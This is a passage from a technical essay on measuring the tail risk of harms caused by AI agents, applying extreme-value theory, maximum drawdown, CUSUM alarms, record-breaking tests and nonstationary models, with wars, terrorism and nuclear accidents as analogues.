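With ξ = 0.5, the frequency of losses falls faster than their size rises, and the average loss is $3 million. With ξ = 1, each band has a tenth as many losses as the one before, but they are ten times as large, so every further band adds another $2.3 million to the average, which grows without limit. If ξ is above 1, each band adds more than the one before.

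Real harms have an upper limit, so their true average must be finite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, proposed a way to include an upper limit *H* without giving up extreme-value methods. They replace each severity *y* with

*L* − *H* ln[(*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*)],

where *L* is the smallest severity considered. This hardly changes values far below the limit. When *L* is tiny, a value at 1% of *H* moves to about 1.005% and one at 50% moves to 69%, but the limit itself moves to infinity. They fit a generalised Pareto tail to the stretched data and then reverse the transformation to find the average, which must now be finite.

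In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) applied the method to 565 conflicts that each caused more than 3,000 casualties between the years 1 and 2015. For the 331 conflicts above 25,000 casualties, they estimated ξ at 1.5, with a standard error of 0.12. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of those conflicts, ξ stayed above 1 more than 99% of the time. They then scaled each conflict to today's population and set the limit at 7.2 billion people. For conflicts above 145,000 scaled casualties, the average in the data was 17.7 million, but the estimated true average was 36.9 million. The average in the data was too low because the data contained too few of the rare, enormous wars that make up much of the true average.

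Historical casualty figures are often little better than guesses, but they can still support such an estimate. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports Hill estimates of the tail exponent for 100,000 versions of the data, each with casualties drawn at random between the lowest and highest figures that historians give. It concludes that the exponent is a less noisy guide than the observed mean, which conventional analyses rely on.

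The upper limit affects the average much more than it affects the return levels that matter in practice. Raising the limit on war casualties from 7.2 to 9 billion increased the estimated average only from 36.9 to 40.4 million, but a limit ten times as high would more than double it. Deaths in war can't exceed the population, but the financial harm from an AI agent has no limit that is as easy to identify. Taleb and Cirillo suggest using a firm's capitalisation as the limit on its own losses, but an agent can cost its customers and strangers far more than its developer is worth.

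### Why ranks can't replace amounts

Like the average of a set of ranks, ξ depends on how the levels are numbered. Suppose incidents reach each level of a scale a tenth as often as the level below. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, severity has an exponential tail and ξ is 0, but if they are numbered 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, it has a power-law tail and ξ is 1. The data therefore can't determine whether the tail is heavy.

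The Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale has known spacing because it measures the logarithm of the radiation released, so an exponential tail in magnitude corresponds to a power law in radiation. The spacing between labels such as "moderate" and "severe" is unknown, so an analyst can estimate how often incidents reach each level but can't extrapolate beyond the top one.

### Terrorist attacks as large as 9/11

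In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a freak event or a predictable result of the pattern among smaller attacks. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. September 11, for which they counted the 2,749 deaths in New York, killed nearly six times as many people as any other attack in the data.

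The researchers removed 9/11 from the data so that it couldn't influence the fit. They then drew a random sample of the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed, fitted a tail distribution to the sampled attacks that killed at least ten people, and calculated the probability of one or more attacks at least as large as 9/11. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results so that the estimate reflected the uncertainty in the fit. They used three kinds of tail distribution, and for the power law they also tried estimating the threshold for each sample instead of fixing it at ten deaths.

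| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, estimated threshold | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The power law had an α of about 1.4, or a ξ of about 0.7. Clauset and Woodard quote the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1, or about 2.4. Under this power law, each deadly attack had only a 0.0027% chance of being at least as large as 9/11, but the chance of at least one that large among 13,274 attacks was about 30%.

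The study best answers whether 9/11 was a freak event, and none of these results suggests that it was. The actual probability is much less certain. Statistical tests couldn't establish which of the three tail models fitted best, and the choice changes the estimate by a factor of three. When Clauset and Woodard modelled each type of weapon separately, the estimate rose to 56%, well above the 11–35% they give as their main result.

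Their forecast for 2012–2021 depended even more on how many attacks there would be. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack as large as 9/11 was 19–46%. It fell to 4–12% with 400 attacks a year and rose to 64–94% with 10,000. The number of deadly attacks a year had grown from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. Someone forecasting AI incidents would similarly need to forecast how much people will use the system.

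Other statisticians doubted that history alone could support such predictions. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objected to using broad historical trends to predict rare events over timescales that policymakers can't use. Clauset and Woodard replied in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that attack sizes follow a surprisingly smooth distribution, which suggests that less severe attacks can be used to make accurate estimates about the largest. They had already acknowledged that their method assumes a stable process and that this assumption shouldn't be expected to hold over very long periods.

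### Nuclear accidents that may not fit the tail

Nuclear accidents have a much heavier tail. In the 2017 version of their study, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, and a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. These estimates do not account for safety improvements made after Fukushima.

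A simple calculation gives similar figures. With 388 reactors and 0.003 accidents above $20 million per reactor per year, the world should have about 1.16 such accidents a year. If α is 0.5, about 1.1% of them would cost at least as much as Fukushima's $166 billion, and there is an even chance of one within 54 years. If α is 0.6, the share falls to 0.45% and the period lengthens to 134 years. The data can't rule out a difference of 0.1 in α, which is enough to more than double the period.

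The calculation assumes that the largest accidents follow the same tail distribution as smaller ones. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) introduced a debate about extreme events that don't. A dragon-king is an event that some additional process has made larger than the distribution of smaller events would predict. A nuclear accident might become one when operators lose control and one failure sets off others. Similarly, an AI agent that makes occasional payment errors might cause a far larger loss if it began passing faulty instructions to other agents.

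The strongest evidence for nuclear dragon-kings comes from radiation releases. Wheatley and colleagues examined 15 releases with a magnitude above 3.5. Four of them (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym) have magnitudes between 7 and 8, while the others are all below about 5. If all 15 had come from a single exponential distribution, evidence this strong for a separate group would have appeared only about 4% of the time. For costs, a similar test on the three largest accidents gave a probability of about 10%, which is weak evidence.

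The main difficulty is the small sample. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concluded that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, meaning outliers from the distribution that fits smaller accidents, but noted that its tests lose power when they cover only the top 20 losses. A later study with much more data on accident precursors, *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, also found a Pareto distribution with a separate regime for the largest events. This supports the dragon-king finding, but precursors are warning events, and most never became accidents.

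The worst incident can be much larger than the second largest without being a dragon-king. In a power-law tail, the probability that the largest incident is at least *r* times the second largest is *r*<sup>−α</sup>. With the α that Clauset and Woodard estimated for terrorism, the probability of a gap at least as wide as the one below 9/11 is about 9%. With an α of 0.55, the largest incident has an almost 50% chance of being at least four times the second largest. B's worst loss is exactly four times its second largest, so that ratio is no reason to suspect a separate process.

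The dispute matters in practice because dragon-kings make small incidents a poor guide to large ones. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues calculated the total annual cost that nuclear accidents had a 1% chance of exceeding. It was $54 billion with one tail for all accidents and their lowest accident rate, but $332 billion with a heavier tail for the largest accidents and their highest rate. Setting an upper limit on damage doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the estimate depends on the limit. They put the average annual cost at about $1.5 billion if no accident could be worse than Fukushima, and at about $5.5 billion if one could be ten times worse.

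### The largest errors of machine-learning models

De Carvalho and Richards (2026) write in *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* that researchers have only recently begun to combine extreme-value theory with AI. But researchers have now used the theory to forecast the worst behaviour of language models, and Michelucci and Venturini applied it to simpler models that predict a number. Developers usually judge these simpler models by their average error, which can hide a few very large errors.

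Michelucci and Venturini repeatedly split a dataset at random, trained a model on one part and tested it on the other. They then fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to the largest error from each test set. In their first experiment, they generated 10,000 artificial datasets in which the correct answer followed a curve with random noise, and used linear regression, which fits a straight line. The average error was 6.97, but in 5% of test sets of 50 predictions, the largest error was at least 27.4.

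The paper describes 27.4 as a limit that the model's error stays below in 95% of cases, but each case is a whole test set. If errors are independent, the error on a single prediction stays below 27.4 about 99.9% of the time. The paper's threshold method gave a 95% level of 21.0, which applies only to errors above 15.

They also tested linear regression on real data. For 442 people with diabetes, the average error in predicting the disease's progression was 44.9 points, and the 95% level for the largest error was 177.2. For life expectancy in different countries, the average error was 2.8 years and the reported 95% level was 25.6 years. If the published parameters are correct, that last figure is wrong, because they imply an upper limit of 23.5 years and a 95% level of about 21.3. The 95% level is still several times the average error in both tests, but the discrepancy shows that an extrapolated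 figure can easily be wrong without looking implausible.

The uncertainty in these estimates is probably also larger than it appears. For the diabetes data, the 95% range for ξ runs only from −0.330 to −0.320. Michelucci and Venturini got many maxima by repeatedly splitting the same 442 records, so the patient whose outcome is hardest to predict appears in about a fifth of the test sets. More splits narrow the range without adding patients. Developers who resample the same set of incidents many times would have the same problem.

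In all these experiments ξ was negative, so the errors had an upper limit. That makes sense for the artificial data, where the inputs and noise had fixed bounds, but it is little reason to expect a limit on the harm from an agent that can move money. The harm from a prediction error also depends on what people do with the prediction. Michelucci and Venturini acknowledge that their method assumes errors follow the same distribution over time, and that small datasets make it less reliable.

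Their comparison of seven kinds of model on artificial data is more relevant to comparing developers. Two of the best were gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision rules, and a support vector regressor, which fits a smooth curve. The published parameters imply that the largest error is below about 8.0 for gradient boosting and 8.5 for the support vector regressor in 95% of test sets, so gradient boosting looks safer at that level. But its estimated ξ is closer to zero, and the implied upper limit on its errors is 13.5, compared with 9.3 for the support vector regressor. The support vector regressor therefore looks safer for errors so large that fewer than about one test set in 300 contains them.

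## Maximum drawdown and runs of incidents

The largest loss in B's record and the tail estimates don't depend on the order of the incidents, but order matters to whoever has to pay for the losses. Five moderate failures in one month can exhaust a reserve that would have covered the same failures spread over five years. Investors measure such runs of losses with maximum drawdown, the largest fall in a portfolio's value from a peak to a later low.

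### The measure in finance

If V(*t*) is the value of a portfolio at time *t*, its maximum drawdown over a period of length *T* is

D<sub>max</sub> = max [V(*s*) − V(*t*)] over all times 0 ≤ *s* ≤ *t* ≤ *T*.

A portfolio that rises from $100 to $150, falls to $120, recovers to $140, falls to $90 and ends at $160 has a maximum drawdown of $60, the drop from $150 to $90. It made a profit, and neither of its two falls was larger than $50. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014) explain in *Drawdown* that investors still care about the $60 because someone who has borrowed to invest may have to sell at the bottom and miss the recovery.

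Many funds divide each drop by the peak before it, which can change which drop is largest. In *A Drawdown Formula for Stock Trading Via Linear Feedback*, Malekpour and Barmish give the example of an account that drops from 0.2 to 0.05 and later from 10 to 5. The second drop is larger in money, but the first is larger as a percentage (75% against 50%). In *On Control of Drawdown*, Hsieh (2026) defines a percentage version that requires a peak above zero. A running total of harm may have no such peak, so only the absolute version, which doesn't divide by the peak, is useful for incidents.

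Developers of AI trading agents already report maximum drawdown. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FaVOR*, used share prices from 2025 to test a system in which language models devise trading signals. Its maximum drawdown was 8.5% on the Chinese CSI 500 index and 4.4% on the American S&P 500, the smallest of the ten methods they compared. The next smallest were 12.6% and 14.0%. Lu, Chou and Chen (2025), in *P1GPT*, also list low drawdowns among their system's merits. These figures measure a strategy's losses in simulated trading on past prices, not how safely the agent behaved.

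### Drawdown and record length

All ten methods in the *FaVOR* comparison traded over the same year, which matters because a longer record tends to have a larger drawdown. In *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion*, Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004) showed how fast the drawdown grows in a standard model of random movement. The model has a drift μ, the average change per unit of time, and a volatility σ, the size of the random movements around that average. The expected maximum drawdown grows with the logarithm of the record's length *T* if the drift is positive, with the square root of *T* if it is zero, and in proportion to *T* if it is negative. This table uses a monthly volatility of 1 and the formulas as Malekpour and Barmish restate them.

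| Monthly drift | Leading term | 100 months | 1,000 months | 10,000 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | (σ²/2μ) ln *T* | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 1.25σ√*T* | 12.5 | 39.6 | 125 |
| −0.5 | −μ*T* | 52 | 502 | 5,002 |

(For a positive drift, the long-run formula that Malekpour and Barmish print is twice what their own exact formula implies, so the first row follows the exact one.)

Investors often overlook the effect of a record's length on its maximum drawdown. Liu, in *What a CAIA Member Should Know*, observes that they watch a manager's worst drawdown but have no accepted way to work out how much a manager with a long career should be expected to lose. The Calmar ratio, which divides the annual return by the maximum drawdown, also depends on the record's length, and CFA Institute's *Sculpting investment portfolios maximum drawdown and optimal portfolio strategy* (2013) tells analysts to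 compare it only over identical periods. Magdon-Ismail and Atiya (2004), in *Maximum Drawdown*, proposed scaling laws to adjust for different record lengths.

Chance can still distort a comparison of maximum drawdowns when the records are the same length. In *The pros and cons of drawdown as a statistical measure of risk*, Harding points out that if two funds have equal volatility, the one with the higher expected return may well have the larger maximum drawdown. He warns that conclusions drawn from a single maximum drawdown are precarious.

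### A running total for incidents

A portfolio can rise as well as fall, but incidents only add harm. To apply drawdown to them, we need something that makes the total rise. One option is an allowance *c* for each unit of exposure. If X<sub>*i*</sub> is the harm done during unit *i*, the running total after *n* units is

S<sub>*n*</sub> = *cn* − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X<sub>*n*</sub>).

This adaptation is a construction for testing the idea, not a measure taken from the safety literature.

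Suppose a developer, E, has an agent that does the same amount of work every month. E sets an allowance of $2 million a month. The amounts for one year are below, in millions of dollars.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | −6 | −4 | −2 |
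| Fall from peak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The total peaks at $6 million in month 4 and reaches its low of −$6 million in month 10, so the maximum drawdown is $12 million. The run of bad months from 5 to 7 lowers the total by $9 million, more than the $7 million lost in month 10, the worst single month. Looking only for the worst month would therefore miss the costlier episode.

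Depending on their order, the same twelve months could have produced a drawdown anywhere from 7, with quiet months between the bad ones, to 16, with the bad months in a row. E's drawdown of 12 is unremarkable because 31% of all possible orders give 12 or more. The run therefore isn't evidence that E's bad months cluster. Comparing a record with shuffled copies of itself is a simple check for clustering that requires no assumption about the tail.

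Drawdown has an advantage over the largest incident because it doesn't depend on how a month's harm is divided into incidents. Whether E records the harm in month 10 as one incident of $9 million or nine of $1 million, the drawdown is the same, but the largest incident differs by a factor of nine. Drawdown does depend on the length of the reporting period. If E published only quarterly totals, with an allowance of 6 a quarter, the maximum drawdown would be 6 instead of 12, because neither the peak in month 4 nor the low in month 10 falls at the end of a quarter. Goldberg and Mahmoud describe the same effect in markets, where a crash that reverses within the day doesn't appear in daily prices.

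The allowance determines how the drawdown grows, because the drift of the running total is the allowance minus the average harm. E's average harm is $2.17 million a month, slightly above the allowance. If that continued, the drift would be negative and the drawdown would eventually grow in proportion to the length of the record. It would then mostly measure how far the average harm exceeded the allowance.

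### The same calculation in quality control

The last row of E's table is a CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which engineers use to notice when a production process has gone wrong. Baron and Malov (2025), in *Practical properties of the CUSUM process*, define it as

W₀ = 0, W<sub>*n*+1</sub> = max(W<sub>*n*</sub> + Y<sub>*n*+1</sub>, 0).

For incidents, Y is the month's harm minus the allowance. W rises by the excess when harm exceeds the allowance and declines when harm falls short of it, but never below zero. The fall from a peak behaves the same way, since it grows with each net loss, shrinks with each net gain and returns to zero when the total reaches a new peak, so the maximum drawdown is the highest value that the CUSUM reaches. Zhang and Hadjiliadis (2009) also make this connection in *Formulas for the Laplace Transform of Stopping Times*, noting that statisticians call the moment when a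 drawdown first reaches a given size a CUSUM stopping time.

Ewan Page, who introduced the method, proposed raising an alarm when W crosses a fixed threshold. Later researchers proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other rule has a shorter expected delay in the worst case. Suppose each step Y is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of that month's data in a bad period to its probability in a normal one. Baron and Malov show that the maximum of W is then the standard likelihood-ratio statistic for testing whether a temporary bad period occurred at any point in the record.

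This gives a principled way to choose an allowance. If E normally has one incident a month and wants to detect a period with two a month, and incidents occur independently, a month with *x* incidents contributes

*x* ln 2 − 1 = ln 2 × (*x* − 1.44).

E should therefore count incidents and allow 1.44 a month, a figure between the normal and the bad rate. Baron and Malov's formulas also imply a threshold for W. If nothing has changed, the chance that W reaches ln[(*n* + 1)/0.05] at any point in *n* months is at most 5%. This threshold corresponds to a drawdown of about 8.0 incidents for one year and about 11.2 for ten years. It rises with the length of the record because a longer record is more likely to contain a bad run by chance.

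### The same calculation in insurance

Actuaries describe an insurer's surplus with the Cramér–Lundberg model, which *On the optimal dividend problem for a spectrally negative Lévy process* (2007) uses as its starting point. In this model, the insurer begins with some capital, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims as they arrive. E's running total is a surplus of this kind with no starting capital, in which the allowance takes the place of premiums and each month's harm takes the place of claims.

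An insurer that charged E $2 million a month and kept all its profits would have needed $6 million of starting capital to survive the year, because the lowest point of the running total was −6. If it paid out everything above its starting capital as dividends, it would have needed $12 million, the maximum drawdown, because the $6 million it earned before month 5 would have gone to shareholders instead of covering later claims. Maximum drawdown is the reserve needed by someone who can't save the gains from good periods.

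The 2007 paper notes that an insurer that pays dividends in this way will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Similarly, if the distribution of harm stays the same and harm can exceed the allowance, then for any fixed reserve, a long enough record of incidents will contain a larger drawdown. *Generalized Expected Discounted Penalty Function at General Drawdown for Lévy Risk Processes* (Wang, Chen and Li, 2019) uses the time of a drawdown, instead of ruin, as an indicator of an insurer's risk.

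With light tails, the probability that a drawdown exceeds *h* falls roughly as *e*<sup>−*Rh*</sup>. Actuaries call *R* the adjustment coefficient. According to *On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* (2008), a large coefficient means low risk, because the total can climb far before a sizeable drawdown occurs. In the Brownian model *R* is 2μ/σ², so doubling the positive drift μ doubles *R* and halves the amount that a tenfold longer record adds to the expected maximum drawdown.

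### When one incident decides the drawdown

When large losses are independent and heavy-tailed, maximum drawdown adds little information beyond the largest single loss, because a very large total almost always comes from one very large loss rather than from many moderate ones. Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005) call this *the principle of a single big jump*. *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers* applies it to drawdowns and concludes that the tail of their distribution then has the same shape as that of single losses.

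Suppose B's allowance is $200,000 per million tasks, somewhat more than its average harm. The drawdown must be at least $10 million, the largest loss, and can't exceed $16.35 million, the total of all 100 losses. The order of the incidents therefore can't make the drawdown more than 64% larger than the largest loss. If we ignore the smaller losses, the second largest, $2.5 million, deepens the drawdown only if it occurs within about 12.5 million tasks of the largest, which has a 23% chance of happening. By contrast, if the 100 losses rose from $1,000 to $100,000 in equal steps, the worst order could produce a drawdown close to 50 times the largest loss.

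Wu (2026), in *When is the deepest drawdown also the longest?*, proves that with light tails and a positive drift, the deepest drawdown in a long record is almost never the one that takes longest to recover from. If monthly changes follow a bell curve, the deepest drawdown lasts about half as long as the longest. With power-law losses, the deepest and the longest become the same episode, because one loss creates both the depth and the deficit that later gains must make up. The depth of the worst drawdown then grows with the number of episodes as a single maximum does.

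Wu's result for power laws requires α to be above 1. B's α is ½, so its theoretical average harm is infinite and no fixed allowance can keep the drift positive. An allowance that looks large enough after 100 million tasks will eventually be too small as the number of tasks grows.

A CUSUM can still detect changes in a heavy tail if it uses logarithms. The likelihood-ratio step for detecting a fall in α depends on ln *x* rather than on the loss *x* itself. For losses that start at $1,000, a $10 million loss then counts only four times as much as a $10,000 loss. The resulting sum is better evidence of a change, but it no longer measures the amount of harm.

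Markets provide a counterexample to the single big jump. *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (2014) examined large drawdowns that included at least one unusually large price move. Such moves accounted for only 35–45% of the drawdown on average, even though price moves have heavy tails. The rest came from successive smaller losses, which the paper attributes to dependence between price moves. The theorems behind the single big jump assume independence, which an agent with a persistent fault would also violate. Its failures might all be moderate but continue for weeks before anyone found the cause.

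Drawdown is most useful when incidents come in runs. Goldberg and Mahmoud fitted a model to American shares and bonds in which each return depends partly on the previous one. The strength of that dependence correlated much more closely with their drawdown measure than with volatility or expected shortfall, which ignores the order of losses.

### Objections to the allowance

The choice of allowance can decide which of two developers appears more dangerous. For example, E can be compared with a second developer whose agent did the same amount of work and caused $13 million of harm in one month and none in the other eleven.

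| Monthly allowance ($ million) | E's maximum drawdown | Second developer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 13 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |

With no allowance, the drawdown is the total harm, and E looks twice as bad as the second developer. With a large allowance, the drawdown is the worst month's harm minus the allowance, and the second developer looks worse. Choosing an allowance means judging how much routine harm to disregard, which can't be calculated. Publishing the whole table at least shows the allowance at which the developers' order changes. The CUSUM allowance of 1.44 incidents is less arbitrary, but it still depends on a judgement that a doubling of the incident rate is the change worth detecting.

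Severity ranks can't be meaningfully added up. A running total would treat two incidents at level 2 as equal to one at level 4, and renumbering the levels could change the size of the drawdown and the months it covers. Analysts can avoid this by counting incidents at or above a chosen level, but they would then measure only runs of serious incidents.

The hardest objection to answer is that safe work for one customer doesn't repair harm to another. An investor who loses $9 million and later gains $9 million has recovered, but a patient injured in May is no better off if June passes without incident. The drawdown limits such offsetting because credit earned before a peak doesn't count, so E's good start to the year doesn't offset the harm from month 5 onwards. But quiet months within a run do reduce the drawdown. E's agent caused $24 million of harm between months 5 and 10, and six months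 of allowance halved the figure to $12 million.

The allowance can be defended as a benchmark, like the normal defect rate in a factory, which doesn't imply that anyone has been compensated. This defence works well for the CUSUM as an alarm, which is meant to detect deterioration, but poorly for drawdown as a score for a developer. It is especially weak for deaths, because the score would leave out a set number of them. A developer that publishes a drawdown should give the total harm over the same months alongside it.

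### Conditional drawdown and frequency curves

Because the maximum is a single unstable figure, some analysts average several large drawdowns instead. Conditional drawdown at risk averages a chosen fraction of the drawdowns along one path, taking the largest. For E, the largest quarter of the monthly drawdowns are 12, 10 and 9, which average 10.3. Goldberg and Mahmoud's conditional expected drawdown takes the maximum drawdown of each of many periods and averages those above a high threshold. They illustrated it with six-month periods of the S&P 500 from 1950 to 2013. Most AI systems have records too short to divide this way, so their developers would have to simulate the periods and rely on the simulation model.

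Engineers who assess dams and chemical plants usually plot how often accidents kill at least *N* people, for every value of *N*. The same curve works for financial losses. Per 100 million tasks, A has 30 losses of at least $10,000 and B has 31, and both have 10 of at least $100,000, so their curves almost coincide where they overlap. A's curve stops at $100,000 because its record is shorter. The frequency curve therefore compares A and B much more fairly than the largest loss or the drawdown does. It needs no allowance and works with ranks, but it discards the dates, so it can't distinguish a run of failures from the same failures spread over several years.

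## When the system changes during the record

A frequency curve combines incidents from last week and from three years ago as if the same system had caused them all. In three years, B may have replaced the model inside its agent several times, and other things can change too.

| Change | Example | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | B installs a new model in its agent | The incident rate and the tail may both shift |
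| Tools and permissions | An agent that drafted payments can now send them | The same mistakes cost more |
| Users | Hospitals adopt an agent built for shops | New tasks bring new kinds of failure |
| Safeguards | A separate program blocks payments above $50,000 | Single large losses stop, but runs of small ones may not |
| Monitoring | Staff start to review every failed task | More incidents enter the record, though no more happen |

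These changes can interact. Suppose an agent makes 100 dangerous errors per million tasks and a monitor catches 99 of them. A better model might make only ten, but if they are so unusual that the monitor catches only five, the number that cause harm rises from one to five.

An analyst can allow for a change only if the record shows which tasks and incidents came before it. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a log that records the software version, inputs and driving conditions for every decision by a car's safety monitor. They found that when a log recorded failures but not their type, even an assessor who tried to use the data conservatively could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

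### Why pooling misleads

Suppose a developer's agent has completed 100 million tasks, the first 90 million on a version that causes one severe incident per 100 million tasks and the last 10 million on a version that causes one per million. We would expect 0.9 severe incidents from the old version and 10 from the new one, so the pooled rate is 10.9 per 100 million tasks. This overstates the old version's rate by a factor of about 11 and understates the new version's by a factor of about 9.

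The error matters most to people who depend on the new version. It has a 63% chance of causing a severe incident in its next million tasks, but the pooled rate implies a chance of only 10%.

Pooling can also hide a heavy tail. Suppose the old version caused 90 losses with an α of 2 and the new version caused 10 with an α of 1, with a minimum loss of $1,000 for both. Most of the small losses come from the old version, but about 92% of the losses above $100,000 should come from the new one. An analyst who fits one power law to all 100 losses will get an α of about 1.8 and expect one loss in 285,000 to exceed $1 million, while the true figure for the new version is one in 1,000.

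### New worst incidents as a test for change

Outsiders often don't know when a developer changed its system, or whether it did. They may still be able to detect a change from how often the system sets a new worst. Call a year record-breaking if its worst incident exceeds the worst of every earlier year, and count the first year as record-breaking too. If exposure is equal and nothing changes, each of the first *n* years is equally likely to contain the worst incident so far. The probability that year *n* is record-breaking is therefore 1/*n*, as Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains. The expected number of record-breaking years in a decade is

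1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9,

and the last year has a one-in-ten chance of being the worst.

These figures hold for any tail, and even for ranks if there are no ties. Krug also shows that whether one year breaks the record is independent of whether any other year does, so the probability of a given number of record-breaking years can be calculated exactly. Six or more in ten years would occur about 2% of the time without any change. The test is much worse at detecting improvement. The lowest possible count is one, when the first year remains the worst, and that happens by chance in 10% of ten-year records. Getting this down to 5% would take a 20-year record.

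Growth in use breaks the assumption of equal exposure. Krug describes a model that the mathematician Yang devised to explain why athletes break Olympic records so often. If N<sub>*n*</sub> is the number of tasks in year *n*, the probability that year *n* is record-breaking is

N<sub>*n*</sub> / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N<sub>*n*</sub>).

If use multiplies by *a* every year, the probability that the latest year is the worst so far approaches (*a* − 1)/*a*. When use doubles every year, that chance is about even, although the risk per task hasn't changed. Ten such years should contain 5.8 record-breaking ones on average. An analyst who forgot about the growth would take six as strong evidence that the agent was getting more dangerous. Yang found that growth couldn't explain the Olympic records, because he estimated that the number of athletes grew by only about 8% between Games. Later researchers added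 a steady improvement in performance to the model.

An analyst can correct for growth in use by comparing periods of equal exposure instead of equal time, but those periods can differ greatly in length. If the number of tasks doubles every year for ten years, half of the tasks fall in the final year. If an analyst divided the tasks equally among ten periods, the first would last more than six years and the last about ten weeks.

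Heavy tails make the test weak even when exposure is equal, because the worst losses vary so much by chance that even a tenfold change in severity is hard to see in them. Krug calculated that if severities grow in proportion to *n*<sup>*g*</sup> and have a power-law tail, the probability that year *n* is record-breaking rises from 1/*n* to only about (1 + *g*α)/*n*. Suppose α is ½, as it is for B, and severities grow in proportion to time. Losses in year ten are then ten times as large as in year one, but the chance that year ten is the worst so far is only roughly 15%, compared with 10% if severities didn't grow. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012), a review, also concludes that a widening power-law distribution doesn't systematically change how often new records occur in the long run.

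### Letting the tail change

Analysts can instead build the change into an extreme-value model. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026) does this for the French climate. Its generalised extreme value distribution has a location that moves with a covariate X<sub>*t*</sub>, a second quantity measured over the same period:

μ<sub>*t*</sub> = μ₀ + μ₁X<sub>*t*</sub>.

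The covariate there is approximately the mean temperature over Europe in year *t*. For an AI agent, it could be the date, the share of tasks in which the agent may spend money, or the model's score on a capability test. If it were the test score, the coefficient μ₁ would measure how much worse the typical worst incident becomes with each extra point.

*Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) recommends covariates that are causally connected to the extremes and, for projections, that scientists can predict credibly. A developer can measure a model's capability before releasing it, so projection from capability is possible. It is much less clear whether greater capability causes larger incidents, since a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes but have wider permissions.

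If the system changes at a known moment, such as a release, the covariate can be a switch. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) examined fifteen road junctions before and after a change to the signals that gives pedestrians a head start over turning cars. It sets the scale of the generalised Pareto distribution to

σ<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(β₀ + β₁*t*),

where *t* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The scale after the change is therefore *e*<sup>β₁</sup> times the scale before it, and a β₁ clearly different from zero suggests that the change had an effect. *Non-Stationary Wireless Channel Modeling Approach Based on Extreme Value Theory* (2021) goes further and cuts a radio signal at each change point, then estimates a separate threshold, scale and shape for each stretch. The equivalent for an agent is a separate record for every version.

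These models lack the theoretical backing of the stationary ones. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* explains that without stationarity there is no general theorem that maxima follow a generalised extreme value distribution, so analysts use that distribution only as a template. They also usually hold the tail shape ξ constant because it is the hardest parameter to estimate, but a new version of an agent might change it.

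Flexibility also costs data. *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels* (2020) considers four possible covariates and lets each of three parameters either vary or stay fixed, which already produces 29 different models. D's ten-year record, with its 40 losses above $1 million, would struggle to support even one change point. Suppose D released a new version exactly halfway through, after 20 of the losses. These are the differences that D would need to establish a change at the usual 95% level, if ξ is about 0.5:

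| Quantity | Smallest convincing difference |
|---|---|
| Rate of losses above $1 million | 27 losses in one half and 13 in the other |
| Scale σ, with the same ξ in both halves | A factor of about 2.4 |
| Tail shape ξ | About 0.9 |

A change of 0.9 in ξ could turn a tail with a finite average loss into one with an infinite average, so D could miss a very dangerous change. If D released a new version every three months, each version would have about one loss above the threshold, which is too few to fit a tail.

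A two-stage Bayesian model is a compromise between pooling the versions' records and analysing them separately. Each version has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution that the analyst estimates from all the versions together. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, raise two difficulties. The analyst has to put a probability on every possible form of the common distribution and show that the systems are similar enough to share one.

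### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

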